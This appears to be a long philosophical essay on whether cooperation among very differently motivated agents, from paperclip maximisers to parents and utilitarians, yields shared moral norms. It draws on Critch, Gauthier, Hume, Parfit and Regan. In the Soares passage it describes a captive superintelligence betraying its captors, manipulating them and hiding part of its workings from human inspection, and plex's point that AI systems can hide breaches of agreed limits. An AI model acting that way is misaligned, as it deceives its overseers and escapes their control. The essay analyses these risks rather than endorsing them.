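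Wei Dai's objection starts from his own work with AI coding agents. When an agent goes in the wrong direction, he shuts it down and takes back its resources, and his agents do the same to agents they have created. He imagines a whole civilisation run this way, with countless agents aligned to a central superintelligence that took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. Such a civilisation might think stealing is good, because asking permission wastes resources, or it might never consider the question.

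He concludes that the norm against stealing depends on two human limitations. Humans can't give each other the same values, so they are tempted to steal, and a human thief can't create loyal agents to make full use of what he takes.

Critch asks where one agent ends and another begins. If Wei Dai intervened after most of the words a coding agent produced, it would be strange to call it a separate agent. Another commenter points out that these agents currently have no resource rights, so it isn't clear that anyone has stolen from them under Critch's definition. On this view, Wei Dai's civilisation does not approve of stealing, because almost nothing that happens inside it counts as stealing.

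Wei Dai also suspects that Critch chose stealing because humans care about it so much. Critch replies that he started from mathematical work on how to distinguish an agent from its environment. He noticed that norms of respecting agents' boundaries tend to exist where agents persist, and only then looked for an English word for taking things across a boundary. In any case, everyone in the imaginary survey gets the question, whether or not they find it interesting.

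Wei Dai's example is consistent with Critch's conclusion, because the members of the centralised civilisation could still work out that most others would answer "bad". But it undermines the claim that every large cooperating society *has* a norm against stealing, since these agents work together on a planetary scale without one. They would need one only when dealing with a neighbour they could not absorb.

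If a civilisation could absorb its neighbour, Critch would say that the conquest was Schelling-bad, because norms between civilisations work much like norms within them. He thinks such invasions probably happen anyway. The verdict would not help the victims much unless other civilisations were strong enough to act on it.

### Does the definition contain the conclusion?

Critch defines stealing as something that violates permission and destabilises expectations, so the conclusion that stealing is bad is unsurprising. He largely accepts this. The opening argument has to be very simple for everyone to recognise it, and he finds the growth of confidence among the respondents more interesting.

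This reply creates a difficulty, because if the verdict is nearly true by definition, most respondents would give it even without trying to match each other's answers. Trying to match would matter much more on a disputed question, but there the respondents may have no obvious answer to start from.

The definition also leaves open where the boundaries lie. A new bakery that takes half of a rival's customers may upset the rival's plans far more than a thief who takes a loaf. Many human societies encourage the new bakery and punish the thief, because they think a baker owns her bread but not her customers. Another society might protect a baker's claim to her customers and let anyone who is hungry take a loaf. Both societies could agree that stealing is bad but disagree about whether taking customers or taking bread counts as stealing.

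### Which population?

The Parisian whose first thought was Notre-Dame asked Gemini, Google's language model, the meeting question in English and French. It answered the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in front of Notre-Dame in French. The obvious moral answer may similarly vary between populations.

Critch's population includes every plausible kind of civilisation, but someone still has to decide how to weight each kind. Suppose a thousand human-like civilisations have a billion members each, and one paperclip civilisation has nine trillion. The paperclip makers supply 90% of the answers if every member counts equally, but almost none if agents with the same final goal count as one. A commenter worries that weighting by resources would give great influence to bacteria and to single agents that have consumed their home planets.

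Critch proposes a way to reduce this dependence. It starts with any distribution D of possible minds. Each mind says which distribution it would consider suitably general, and averaging the answers gives a new distribution, D′. Repeating the process with D′ gives D″, and so on. If the distributions converge, the result is a kind of compromise between the minds. He guesses, with more than 50% confidence, that "stealing is bad" would be the answer at every stage, provided nobody had chosen D to produce a particular result.

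Another commenter fears that the process would favour minds that count only themselves, and a simple case supports this. Suppose such minds make up 10% of D, and all the others consider D itself suitably general. The self-regarding minds give all their weight to themselves and also get 10% of the others' weight, so their share rises to 19% in D′, 27% in D″ and about 89% after twenty rounds.

Critch replies that civilisations do better when their members are aware that others exist and do useful things. That is a good reason to expect successful civilisations to have few self-regarding minds. But in this example even a tiny share of such minds would eventually take over, so he would need to exclude them altogether or change the procedure.

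The imagined aliens may also merely reflect whoever imagines them. Critch guards against this by asking which norms civilisations need to function, instead of guessing what aliens value. This helps, but it doesn't make the aliens a fair sample. Ten strangers in Paris make a guess more reliable because they think independently and come from a population the guesser knows, whereas a thousand imagined aliens all share the biases of the person who imagined them, and the effort to match would amplify those biases.

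Even perfect agreement would not show that the verdict was true. Critch says his result is arguably a limited form of moral realism, because once the population is fixed, the correct answer is the same for every member who considers the question. But agreement is no evidence of truth when each person is trying to say what the others will say, as witnesses might when matching their stories.

### Why act on the answer?

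Critch gives agents with goals three practical reasons to consider which norms every large cooperating society might recognise. Following simple norms lets others identify an agent as a possible partner, and it avoids retaliation and lasting hostility. It also helps Earth's civilisation look like a promising partner to others instead of a threat to contain.

One commenter would rather act on his own considered morality than follow the cosmic answer. He suspects that if civilisations had to choose, they would converge on following their own morality, because the argument for it is simpler. He also says he has no need to coordinate with civilisations that don't exist right now. Critch calls this policy reasonable, and claims only that a moral view that considers everything should give the cosmic answer some weight.

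A related proposal involves more deference. Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* argues that human civilisation probably exists within a "cosmic host", one or more entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom recommends humility towards these entities, which might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences or a divine being. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) breaks his argument into a series of claims, including that an artificial superintelligence could discover the host's preferences. If all the claims are true, humans would have prudential reasons to comply with those preferences, and on some views moral reasons too.

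Bostrom's argument requires that powerful beings exist and have preferences about what we do. Critch's survey has an answer even if humans never meet anyone else, but his practical reasons are much stronger if there are real partners to impress. Those reasons are therefore most convincing on Earth, where a person or country that respects widely recognised boundaries can expect others to notice.

### What a paperclip civilisation could accept

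The paperclip civilisation passes Critch's test easily, because the test requires intelligence and no particular goal.

| Attitude to "stealing is bad" | What it would take in a paperclip civilisation |
|---|---|
| Recognising it | Members work out what other civilisations would answer |
| Endorsing it | Members tell their neighbours that theft is bad, because this attracts trading partners |
| Following it | Members leave their neighbours' metal alone while trade yields more paperclips than raids |

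Different species can reach a shared answer to the cosmic version of a question by setting aside whatever is obvious to one species but not to others. That probably includes love, play and beauty. So even if a civilisation recognises the resulting norms and follows them for a million years, that is no evidence that it shares any of those three.

This gives some support to the modest claim that every large cooperating society has rules against things like theft. It explains why societies with very different goals might adopt such rules when they deal with each other. But it shows only that every society could understand the rules. For example, Wei Dai's civilisation could understand a rule against theft without needing one among its own members.

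Shared recognition would still be useful when two civilisations first met. Suppose humans believe that an asteroid belongs to whoever discovers it, while the paperclip makers believe it belongs to whoever lands on it first. Each side could accuse the other of stealing, but both would know that a stable division is worth having, and so would have reason to negotiate one. The humans might keep the resulting treaty partly because they think it wrong to break a promise, while the paperclip makers would keep it because doing so helped them make more paperclips.

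## Whether a cooperative society must respect outsiders and the powerless

Humans and paperclip makers have reason to keep a treaty over an asteroid as long as each can hurt the other or offer something the other wants. Many beings can do neither, so a society could treat its own members and its strong neighbours fairly and still rob or kill anyone too weak to matter to it.

### Robbers and kingdoms

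In book I of Plato's *Republic*, the character Thrasymachus claims that injustice is stronger and more profitable than justice. Socrates asks him whether a city, an army or a band of robbers could carry out an unjust plan if its members wronged each other. Thrasymachus admits that they couldn't, because they would quarrel and be unable to act together. Socrates concludes that robbers who succeed must have some justice among themselves, since completely unjust robbers would have attacked each other as well as their victims.

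The example of a gang of robbers supports the modest claim that cooperating agents need some rules. The gang needs to agree on how to share the loot, and its members must not betray each other to the authorities. But these rules do not protect the victims. Fair dealing inside the gang makes it more dangerous to travellers, because it allows twenty robbers to act together.

Augustine made a similar comparison in *The City of God*, in the early fifth century. He called kingdoms without justice great bands of robbers, and argued that a robber band is itself a small kingdom, with a leader, a pact that holds it together and an agreed rule for dividing the loot. If the band grows large enough to capture cities and rule their inhabitants, people start calling it a kingdom, though it is just as greedy and only its impunity is new. In a story Augustine retells, a pirate captured by Alexander the Great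 said that the two of them did the same thing, but that people called him a robber for doing it with one small ship and Alexander an emperor for doing it with a great fleet.

The comparison also fits some societies that wrote constitutions and held elections. Philosophers usually present the social contract as an agreement that everyone has reason to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes how Charles Mills and Carole Pateman instead use the idea to explain oppression. They read the contract as a historical agreement among some people to dominate others, which set up and maintained white supremacy and male dominance. On this reading, the parties cooperated partly to exploit everyone else.

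### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interest alone gives people a reason to be moral. He is a contractarian, meaning he thinks moral norms get their force from an agreement that rational people would make. The people in his theory need not care about each other.

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself on each occasion, so it defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, and defects against everyone else. In *Two Gauthiers?*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh summarises Gauthier as arguing that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this disposition brings the highest utility anyone can practically attain. A constrained maximiser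 gives up the profit from betraying its partners, but gains from cooperating with people who would avoid a known cheat.

The argument works only if others can detect an agent's disposition. If nobody could, a straightforward maximiser would claim to be constrained and betray whoever believed it. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

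The standard payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects) show how good these judgements have to be. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the straightforward one fools it with probability q. In all other cases both sides defect. The expected payoffs are then:

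- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

| Share constrained (r) | Chance of mutual recognition (p) | Chance of being fooled (q) | Constrained maximiser gets | Straightforward maximiser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.08 |

Constraint does better than cheating only in the first row. In the second, cheats are too hard to spot, and in the third, there are too few honest partners. A population of cheats therefore has no easy way to become honest, even if its members are fairly good judges of character.

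### Who falls outside the bargain

A constrained maximiser restrains itself only towards agents who would restrain themselves in return, and only because their cooperation is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that parties to the contract must be able to contribute to what the group produces, or at least to threaten its stability. This requirement could exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals, which critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find unacceptable.

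Gauthier does require, under a condition he adapts from John Locke, that nobody start bargaining with gains they made by leaving others worse off. This would rule out robbing someone and then negotiating over what is left. But Gauthier needs the condition largely because people who were coerced into a deal have little reason to keep it. This reason for the condition disappears if the strong party doesn't need its victim to keep any deal.

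In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as one of bargaining. He instead described rational people as cooperators who don't want to waste any possible joint gain, and he proposed a rule for sharing it. The rule divides each person's actual gain from cooperating by the largest gain she could have got, then selects the outcome in which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible. If two people can produce 12 units together and either could in principle receive all of it, each gets 6. If they included a third person who adds nothing, the rule would give her an equal share of 4, and the first two would each lose 2.

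David Hume had already described beings in this position in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures that lived among humans but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us, or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. He believed humans stand in this relation to animals. He also observed that Europeans were so much more powerful than the native peoples of America that they had been tempted to think the same relation held there, and had thrown off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in their treatment of them.

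Hume's creatures still have some protection, but it comes from human kindness rather than any agreement. A paperclip maximiser has no kindness, so they would have no protection against it. Hume's remark about the Europeans points to a further, practical danger. The strong decide who is too weak to be owed justice, and they benefit from deciding wrongly.

### Stronger than anyone and stronger than everyone

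A strong party would rather rob than trade when robbery brings it more. For example, suppose its strength is 10, and each of its neighbours has a strength of 3 and owns metal worth 20. The stronger side always wins a fight, but an attacker loses one unit for each unit of strength it faces. Trading with one neighbour would bring the strong party 5 in total, including all future trade. Robbing that neighbour would bring 20 − 3 = 17, so the strong party robs.

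The neighbours could instead promise to defend each other.

| Neighbours in the alliance | Their combined strength | Strong party's gain from attacking them all | Its gain from trading with them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 34 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 51 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | −12 | 20 |

An alliance of two or three makes no difference to the strong party's decision, but a fourth member makes trade the better choice. Millidge stresses the difference between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". The strong party in the example can beat any one neighbour but not four together. Millidge expects coalition politics to occur in the gap between the two conditions. The gap would close if the strong party's strength grew from 10 to 13, because attacking all four would then bring it 80 − 12 = 68, and the four would need a fifth ally.

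An alliance can also fail because one of its members is bought off. The strong party could pay one of the four neighbours 10 to stay out of the fight. It would then gain 51 from the other three and keep 41 after the payment, compared with the 20 it could get by trading with all four. The neighbour who accepted would be 10 better off until the strong party came back, when nobody would be left to help. A neighbour that foresaw this would refuse, provided it trusted the other three to refuse too. Hume noticed that the strong can be divided in the same way. He thought that men, when united, had enough physical force to subjugate women everywhere, but that women were commonly able to break up this alliance by winning over individual men.

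But alliances don't help a neighbour with no strength. Suppose a fifth neighbour owns metal worth 20 and has a strength of 0. The four allies would gain no strength by admitting it. They might want to keep its metal from the strong party, but they could do that just as well by taking the metal themselves.

### Insurance against becoming weak

In the discussion of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a commenter framed an objection to Critch as one of his own survey questions. The commenter suggested that civilisations all trying to give the same answer would say it is good to exclude sentient beings (those with experiences) from moral consideration when they have no effective power, and to exploit them without limit. Critch replies that this is probably false because sentient beings would generally want a kind of cosmic insurance. Anyone powerful today might be powerless later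 and want mercy, so each has a reason to say that exploiting the powerless is bad and to expect others to say so. He is less confident about this than about stealing.

Such insurance is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough. Suppose an agent can gain 5 by exploiting the powerless and would lose 100 if it became powerless and others exploited it. Let x be the probability that it will become powerless. A norm of mercy saves it 100x on average and deprives it of 5(1 − x), so the norm is worth supporting if x is more than about 4.8%. Most humans have a higher chance than this of becoming frail or disabled one day, so the argument gives them a good selfish reason to protect frail and disabled people, but not chickens, because they don't expect to become chickens. A superintelligence with backups in many star systems might also consider its risk of becoming powerless negligible.

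This protection also depends on the agents who are still powerful. An agent that has lost its power can't make them honour the norm, and they may be tempted to drop it. They would have to keep it going because they might need it themselves later, and those least likely to lose power have the least reason to do so.

### Judgement by onlookers

Critch thinks onlookers could pressure a society to respect outsiders and the powerless when nothing else does. He thinks it reasonably likely that Earth is inside a simulation or a "vivarium", an artificial world built to house living things. Anyone watching from outside might judge how much of a threat we are by how we treat sentient life. If there are no such observers, he thinks it reasonably likely that a civilisation descended from ours will eventually meet aliens, who would judge it on its record.

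The commenter is unconvinced, arguing that nobody has arrived to stop the suffering on Earth, so any powerful observers that exist don't care enough to intervene. The commenter also expects the first powerful aliens we meet to be unusually pragmatic and expansionist, because such civilisations spread furthest. Critch answers that people can recognise a norm that nobody enforces. The commenter replies that what matters is whether anyone follows it, and for the powerless this is clearly the more important question.

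Onlookers can deter abuse only if it changes how they behave towards the abuser. The strong party in the example gains 12 more by robbing a neighbour than by trading with it, so it would stop if onlookers responded by withholding trade worth more than 12 to it. Kind onlookers might do that. Purely self-interested ones would do it only if they took the robbery as a sign that the strong party would cheat them too, which it may not be. PrudentBot, the program described earlier, exploits a partner that always cooperates but reliably cooperates with its own copies. Onlookers who understood that the strong party behaved the same way would know they were safe.

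Another commenter on Critch's essay listed beings of very different abilities, including chimpanzees, pigs, ants and grass, and doubted that any widespread norm stops massively powerful beings from steamrolling much weaker ones. Norms of coordination make obvious sense between beings whose power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, especially if they can communicate. Critch agrees that norms about respecting boundaries apply less strongly to grass than to humans, but he insists that giving grass a little weight is different from giving it none. A little weight can protect beings who are barely in anyone's way, but it is less help to those living on land that someone powerful wants.

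### Why good decision theory is not generosity

FairBot and PrudentBot can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and some theories of rational choice, which their supporters call logical decision theories, recommend similar behaviour. The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks an agent that follows such a theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. He says that people who know of these theories often misunderstand this and imagine that the agents are friendly to each other. He therefore disagrees with those who hope that sufficiently rational agents would be generous without any pressure from others, for example that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars.

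He illustrates this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects you to take that box alone, while another box always contains $1,000. An agent that follows logical decision theory takes only the first box, provided the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if someone has filled both boxes regardless of what the agent will do, the same agent takes both. Likewise, it defects in a single prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock's move doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so the agent gains nothing by cooperating.

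Humans might be in the rock's position. Suppose people have locked up a paperclip maximiser and offer to release it in return for half the universe. After examining it as well as they can, they guess there's a 50% chance it will keep its word, and they decide that an expected quarter of the universe is worth the risk. They would also release a machine that looked the same to them but planned to betray them, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that kept the bargain. The machine therefore has a reason to keep its word only if people would have known in advance if it were going to betray them.

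Soares thinks that people who understood a machine's mind well enough to know this could probably build one that helped them without getting anything in return. He also thinks the machine would be more likely to manipulate its captors than to bargain with them. Caring about its reputation with other superintelligences need not make it keep its word to humans, he points out, because it could hide part of its workings from humans and leave that part readable to a more capable mind. It could then betray the humans and still be a trustworthy partner for its equals.

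His argument is convincing about large shares of the universe. Some of his critics accept that much, but think a machine might still spend a tiny fraction of its resources on keeping humans alive. That is easier to imagine because the fraction is so small, but the machine would still need a reason to do it. An agent that wants only paperclips wouldn't give up even one for nothing, so it would have to get something in return or care about humans at least a little.

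### Cooperation across large gaps in ability

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed a related problem with an AI safety researcher who uses the name plex. According to SayIt's *conversation with plex* (2025), Tang thought their main disagreement was about whether "symbiogenesis" could be more stable in the long run than ordinary symbiosis. In ordinary symbiosis, separate organisms live together and benefit each other, while in symbiogenesis one becomes part of the other, as the ancestors of mitochondria became part of larger cells. Tang accepted that in ordinary symbiosis a single agent would eventually take over.

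Plex argued that gaps in ability between agents tend to widen, because a more capable agent is better at predicting the future and steering it towards what it prefers, including towards futures where it has even more control. In a mixed population of humans and far more capable machines, humans would soon lose control unless strong principles protected them. Humans couldn't solve this by becoming part of a larger agent, because agents that ignored their human parts when making decisions would outcompete those that consulted them.

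They tested this on the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where vastly intelligent machines called Minds run spaceships full of contented humans. Tang suggested that the Minds might be fond of humans the way people are fond of pets. Plex considered the Culture a reasonably successful utopia, but only because the Minds share a commitment to sentient life and would unite against any Mind that abandoned it. If the Minds competed for power, those that devoted fewer resources to their passengers would gradually win. If a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the Minds would meet it using as few resources as possible. Tang compared this to keeping a minimal garden, perhaps with plastic plants, to count as a good citizen.

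Tang was more hopeful that a large enough group could enforce better norms. Companies stopped making Freon, which was destroying the ozone layer, and Tang pointed out that governments agreed to phase it out before the alternatives were commercially viable at scale. Plex thought advanced AI would be much harder to restrain because the profits are so much larger, and because it is easier to hide how far a system has exceeded its agreed limits than to detect it.

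The two still agreed on a great deal. Both wanted a stable order that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves room for many kinds of life. Such an order could protect humans even if they had nothing to offer the machines, but only if its powerful members wanted it to. In the example of the five neighbours, four allies would defend the fifth even though it added nothing to their strength.

### What niceness adds

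In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith calls the missing motive niceness and describes it as responding directly to the preferences of the agents one deals with, so that what they want carries some weight for its own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, although other reasons may outweigh it. He discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asks the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer by very slow-moving aliens whose society Fridman dislikes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Fridman is nice and wouldn't slaughter them all to escape, even if he could get away with it.

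Being nice is different from wanting the universe to contain good things. Someone who wanted only to fill it with happiness might break up existing people and use their atoms for something happier. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an imagined group of law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips and stack them in their gardens. Others may find this a waste, but by ordinary liberal standards it is the collectors' own business. A nice agent respects people's boundaries even when it could make better use of what they own.

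Carlsmith says that in Yudkowsky's picture only hard power and ethics can make a boundary hold. Bargaining relies on hard power. Constrained maximisers, allies and worried onlookers all change what a strong agent gains or loses by mistreating someone, but they don't make it care about the victim. When the victim has nothing to offer and nobody defends it, the agent no longer has a reason to hold back.

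Niceness still works in that case. The earlier measure *a* is the value that an agent puts on each unit of another's payoff, and a bargainer may have an *a* of 0. Suppose that killing a powerless being would gain an agent 20, and that the being values its life at 1,000. The agent will spare it if 1,000*a* is more than 20, so an *a* of just over 0.02 is enough. That little concern wouldn't protect the being's property, however. If metal is worth 20 to each of them, even an agent with an *a* of 0.5 would take it, because it would gain 20 and count the being's loss as only 10. Protecting the metal also requires respect for boundaries, and Carlsmith admits that it's hard to say where boundaries lie. He asks, for example, whether wild animals have a right to their territory.

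Bargaining might indirectly encourage kindness if kind agents attracted more partners. People often judge a possible business partner by how she treats a waiter, since someone who is kind when it brings her no advantage may also be honest when nobody is checking. But a self-interested partner that could read an agent's code would not need this evidence, and would be just as happy with an agent that was reliable only towards its equals.

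Carlsmith does not claim that most agents would converge on niceness, but he thinks humans should be nice even to agents who might not be nice in return. He thinks it very plausible that if a human woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers who did not suffer, she should mostly leave them alone, even if she thought she could make much better use of their metal.

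## Why shared or benevolent values do not guarantee cooperation

In some situations, people fail to cooperate even though they all care about more than themselves and understand the payoffs. The claim that human values lead to cooperation is still appealing, largely because it seems natural to expect people who care about others to cooperate with each other. Carlsmith uses "niceness" for the kind of care that would lead an agent to spare beings that have nothing to offer it.

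### Parents who put their own children first

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two parents who are strangers and can't communicate. Each of their children faces two harms. Each parent can either save her own child from the lesser harm or save the other parent's child from the greater one.

Suppose the parents are Anna and Ben, and the harms are an illness that lasts two weeks and another that lasts three. The table shows how many weeks each child will be ill, with Anna's child first.

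| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Anna's child |
|---|---|---|
| Anna helps her own child | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna helps Ben's child | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna's child will be ill for two fewer weeks if Anna helps her own child. The same is true for Ben, so each helps their own, and both children are ill for three weeks when they could have been ill for two. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although neither parent is acting selfishly.

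The dilemma arises because most people believe that parents have special obligations to their own children. Anna and Ben follow the same rule, but it gives them different aims, because each wants their own child to be well. If they both simply wanted children to be ill for as few weeks as possible, each would help the other's child, because preventing three weeks of illness is better than preventing two. Anna would also do this if she cared about Ben's child more than two-thirds as much as her own. If she cared only half as much, which is still far more than most people care about a stranger's child, she would help her own child instead, and if Ben did the same, both children would be worse off.

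Parfit also describes two parents with four children each, all in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both choose their own, two children survive instead of six. Parfit still thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children, even if this sometimes makes them unable to choose the option that would save more lives. Lawyers acting for clients and governments acting for citizens can face similar dilemmas.

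If Anna and Ben could talk, each could promise to help the other's child if the other promised the same. Anna would make this promise because it would spare her child a week of illness. But she could spare her child two more weeks by breaking it, so the promises work only if both parents take them seriously enough not to help their own children instead.

Larger groups can have the same problem. Parfit imagines poor fishermen who are overfishing to feed their children. Suppose there are ten, and each one who limits his catch loses three meals a week for his family but leaves enough fish for all ten families, including his own, to gain one. If only one fisherman holds back, his family loses two meals. If four hold back, each of their families gets one more meal than if nobody had, and if all ten do, every family gains seven. But a fisherman who ignores the limit while the other nine keep to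 it gains nine. Parfit proposes that each fisherman should hold back if he believes enough others will to make the families of those who hold back better off. In this example, that takes at least four fishermen, including him.

Parfit considered this a revision of common-sense morality, which he thought defeats its own aims in such cases. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, disagrees. He endorses Arthur Kuflik's argument that ordinary morality already requires the fishermen to try to organise a limit and condemns a father whose children benefit unfairly from other families' restraint. Parfit came to accept this point.

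Kuflik's argument supports the claim that human values lead to cooperation, because it implies that those values include a motive to do one's share. But the duty not to free-ride applies only when enough others are doing their share. A fisherman who expects to be the only one limiting his catch would leave his own children hungrier to feed the children of men who do nothing in return.

Adams also points out that impartiality among all parents rarely benefits every child. Usually some would gain and others would lose. The father with the best boat might lose more from a fishing limit than he gained from the extra fish. His love for his children would then give him a reason to oppose the limit.

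### Two utilitarians with the same goal

Anna and Ben would have no dilemma if they had the same aim. Act utilitarians have the same aim, since they believe an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences for the world as a whole. Regan (1980) shows in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* that they can still fail to cooperate.

In his example, Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence whether the other pushes it. Each number is the value of the resulting state of the world.

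| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, Whiff and Poof have both acted rightly, because either of them pushing alone would have reduced the value of the world from 6 to 0. Each has done the best he could, given what the other did, but together they could have reached 10. They would also both have acted rightly if they had both pushed, so the principle permits the best outcome without ensuring it.

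This is a common-payoff game, like the prisoner's dilemma played by two paperclip maximisers. In that dilemma, cooperating produced more paperclips whatever the other player did, but here the better choice depends on what the other player chooses. Two paperclip maximisers could therefore get stuck at a payoff of 6 as easily as two saints could.

A hundred people can get stuck in the same way. In another of Regan's examples, a project worth 110 needs at least 60 of them, and anyone who stays out can work alone to produce something worth 1. If they all stay out, they produce 100 in total. If exactly 60 joined, the total would be 150, but no single person can bring this about, and one person joining alone would reduce the total to 99.

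### Is it obvious what they should do?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill, who knew this about each other, would choose the best combination of acts without having to arrange it. Most people would agree that Whiff and Poof should obviously push their buttons. Regan agrees, but says this doesn't follow from act utilitarianism. If Poof fails to see that he should push and leaves his button alone, act utilitarianism requires Whiff to leave his alone as well.

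Whiff and Poof could each assume that the other is equally likely to push or not, but Regan replies that this works only because of the particular numbers. Pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing only 3, so both push. Suppose instead that the world is worth 5, rather than 0, when Whiff alone pushes. For Whiff, pushing is then worth 7.5 on average and not pushing 3, so he pushes. For Poof, pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing 5.5, so he doesn't. The world ends up worth 5, which is less than if neither had pushed.

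Even if Whiff and Poof agree beforehand to push, they may not both do so. Each should keep the agreement if the other will keep it, and break it if the other will break it. If both break it, each has still done the best he could given what the other did. An agreement helps if it makes each more confident that the other will push, but Regan argues that nothing in act utilitarianism guarantees this effect.

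Two friends who had agreed to push would almost certainly do it, but they would be relying on their habit of trusting each other's word as well as their concern for the world.

### Asking what "we" should do

Regan proposes a theory called cooperative utilitarianism, which tells each agent to do the following:

1. Be ready to act together with anyone else who is willing.
2. Find out who is willing and able to cooperate.
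3. Find out what everyone else will do.
4. Work out the best plan for the willing group, given what the others will do.
5. Do one's own part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof are both willing and recognise this in each other, they both push their buttons. If Poof is asleep, Whiff is the only one willing, so he doesn't push his. Regan argues that people who succeed in following this theory will always produce the best result they could have produced together, however many of them there are. He also argues that no theory can guarantee this if it only specifies which act each person should choose, since the agents also have to pay attention to each other.

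But they can be mistaken about each other. Suppose Poof wants the best outcome and understands the buttons, but wrongly believes that Whiff is selfish and won't push. Poof then won't push his own button, and if Whiff realises this, he won't push either. The world is then worth 6, although both were willing to cooperate. Each may also wonder what the other thinks he thinks, and so on without end. Regan accepts that nobody could hold infinitely many such beliefs. He thinks a few correct ones are enough, provided nobody has a false one further along the sequence.

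The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed a related idea called team reasoning. Someone who reasons individually asks, "What should I do, given what I expect the other person to do?" Whiff cannot settle that question, because what he should expect of Poof depends on what Poof expects of him. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks, "What should we do?", sees that both should push, and pushes.

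This is a plausible account of why most people would push without hesitation. Bacharach thought that whether someone thinks in terms of "I" or "we" depends on how she sees the situation, and that rationality alone doesn't settle it. Sugden emphasised that team members also need some assurance that the others are thinking the same way.

Sometimes team members can't be sure enough that others will also think as team members. Suppose Whiff and Poof each have a 70% chance of thinking as a team member, and otherwise leave their button alone. If team members push, both will push 49% of the time and neither will 9% of the time, so the world will be worth about 5.4 on average. It would be worth 6 if neither ever pushed. Pushing is the better plan only if each one's chance of thinking as a team member is above 75%.

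Team reasoning doesn't require good values either. Two burglars carrying a safe downstairs will think about what "we" should do, and so will the soldiers on each side of a war. Team reasoning can help people achieve a shared aim whether that aim is benevolent or harmful.

Even two people who are certain they are a team may not know who should do what. Regan gives a version of the example in which the world is worth 4 if exactly one person pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. One person should push, but the two are in identical positions, so the payoffs give no basis for choosing which one. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested that in such cases each person should choose at random, with the probabilities that would be best if everyone used them. Here that means an 80% chance of pushing, which gives 3.2 on average. A simple convention, such as that the older person pushes, would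 give 4.

### A shared aim that nobody funds alone

Unlike Whiff and Poof, most people care a lot about their own lives and a little about making the world better. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Each person might be glad to pay for it if everyone else did, but unwilling to pay alone.

In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a million people in the far future each own a galaxy. Each can use it either to run simulations of herself or to create something they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. If a galaxy of her own simulations is worth 1 to her, the outcomes are:

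| | Everyone else funds the shared good | Nobody else does |
|---|---|---|
| She funds the shared good | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| She simulates herself | 1,000.999 | 1 |

Each person is better off simulating herself whatever the others do, but if they all do this, each gets 1 when she could have had 1,000. This has the same structure as the public goods game. The others can't exclude someone who doesn't contribute, because all she wants is for the happy civilisations to exist.

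Making these people moderately more altruistic wouldn't solve the problem. If they valued the shared good ten times as much, they would get 10,000 each if everyone funded it. But each person would still value a galaxy of it only a hundredth as much as a galaxy of her own simulations, so nobody would fund it alone.

Forethought, the research organisation that published this example, also models a world with $100 trillion to spend. People in this model need some basic goods and also want simulations of themselves. They value a dollar spent on the shared good one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on their own simulations.

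| | Basic goods | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls all the money | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When ten billion people each contribute a dollar, each gets ten billion dollars' worth of the shared good, which by her own standards is twice as good as a dollar spent on her own simulations. The people have the same values in every row, so the difference comes from how many have money and whether they can act together.

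### What a tax or a contract adds

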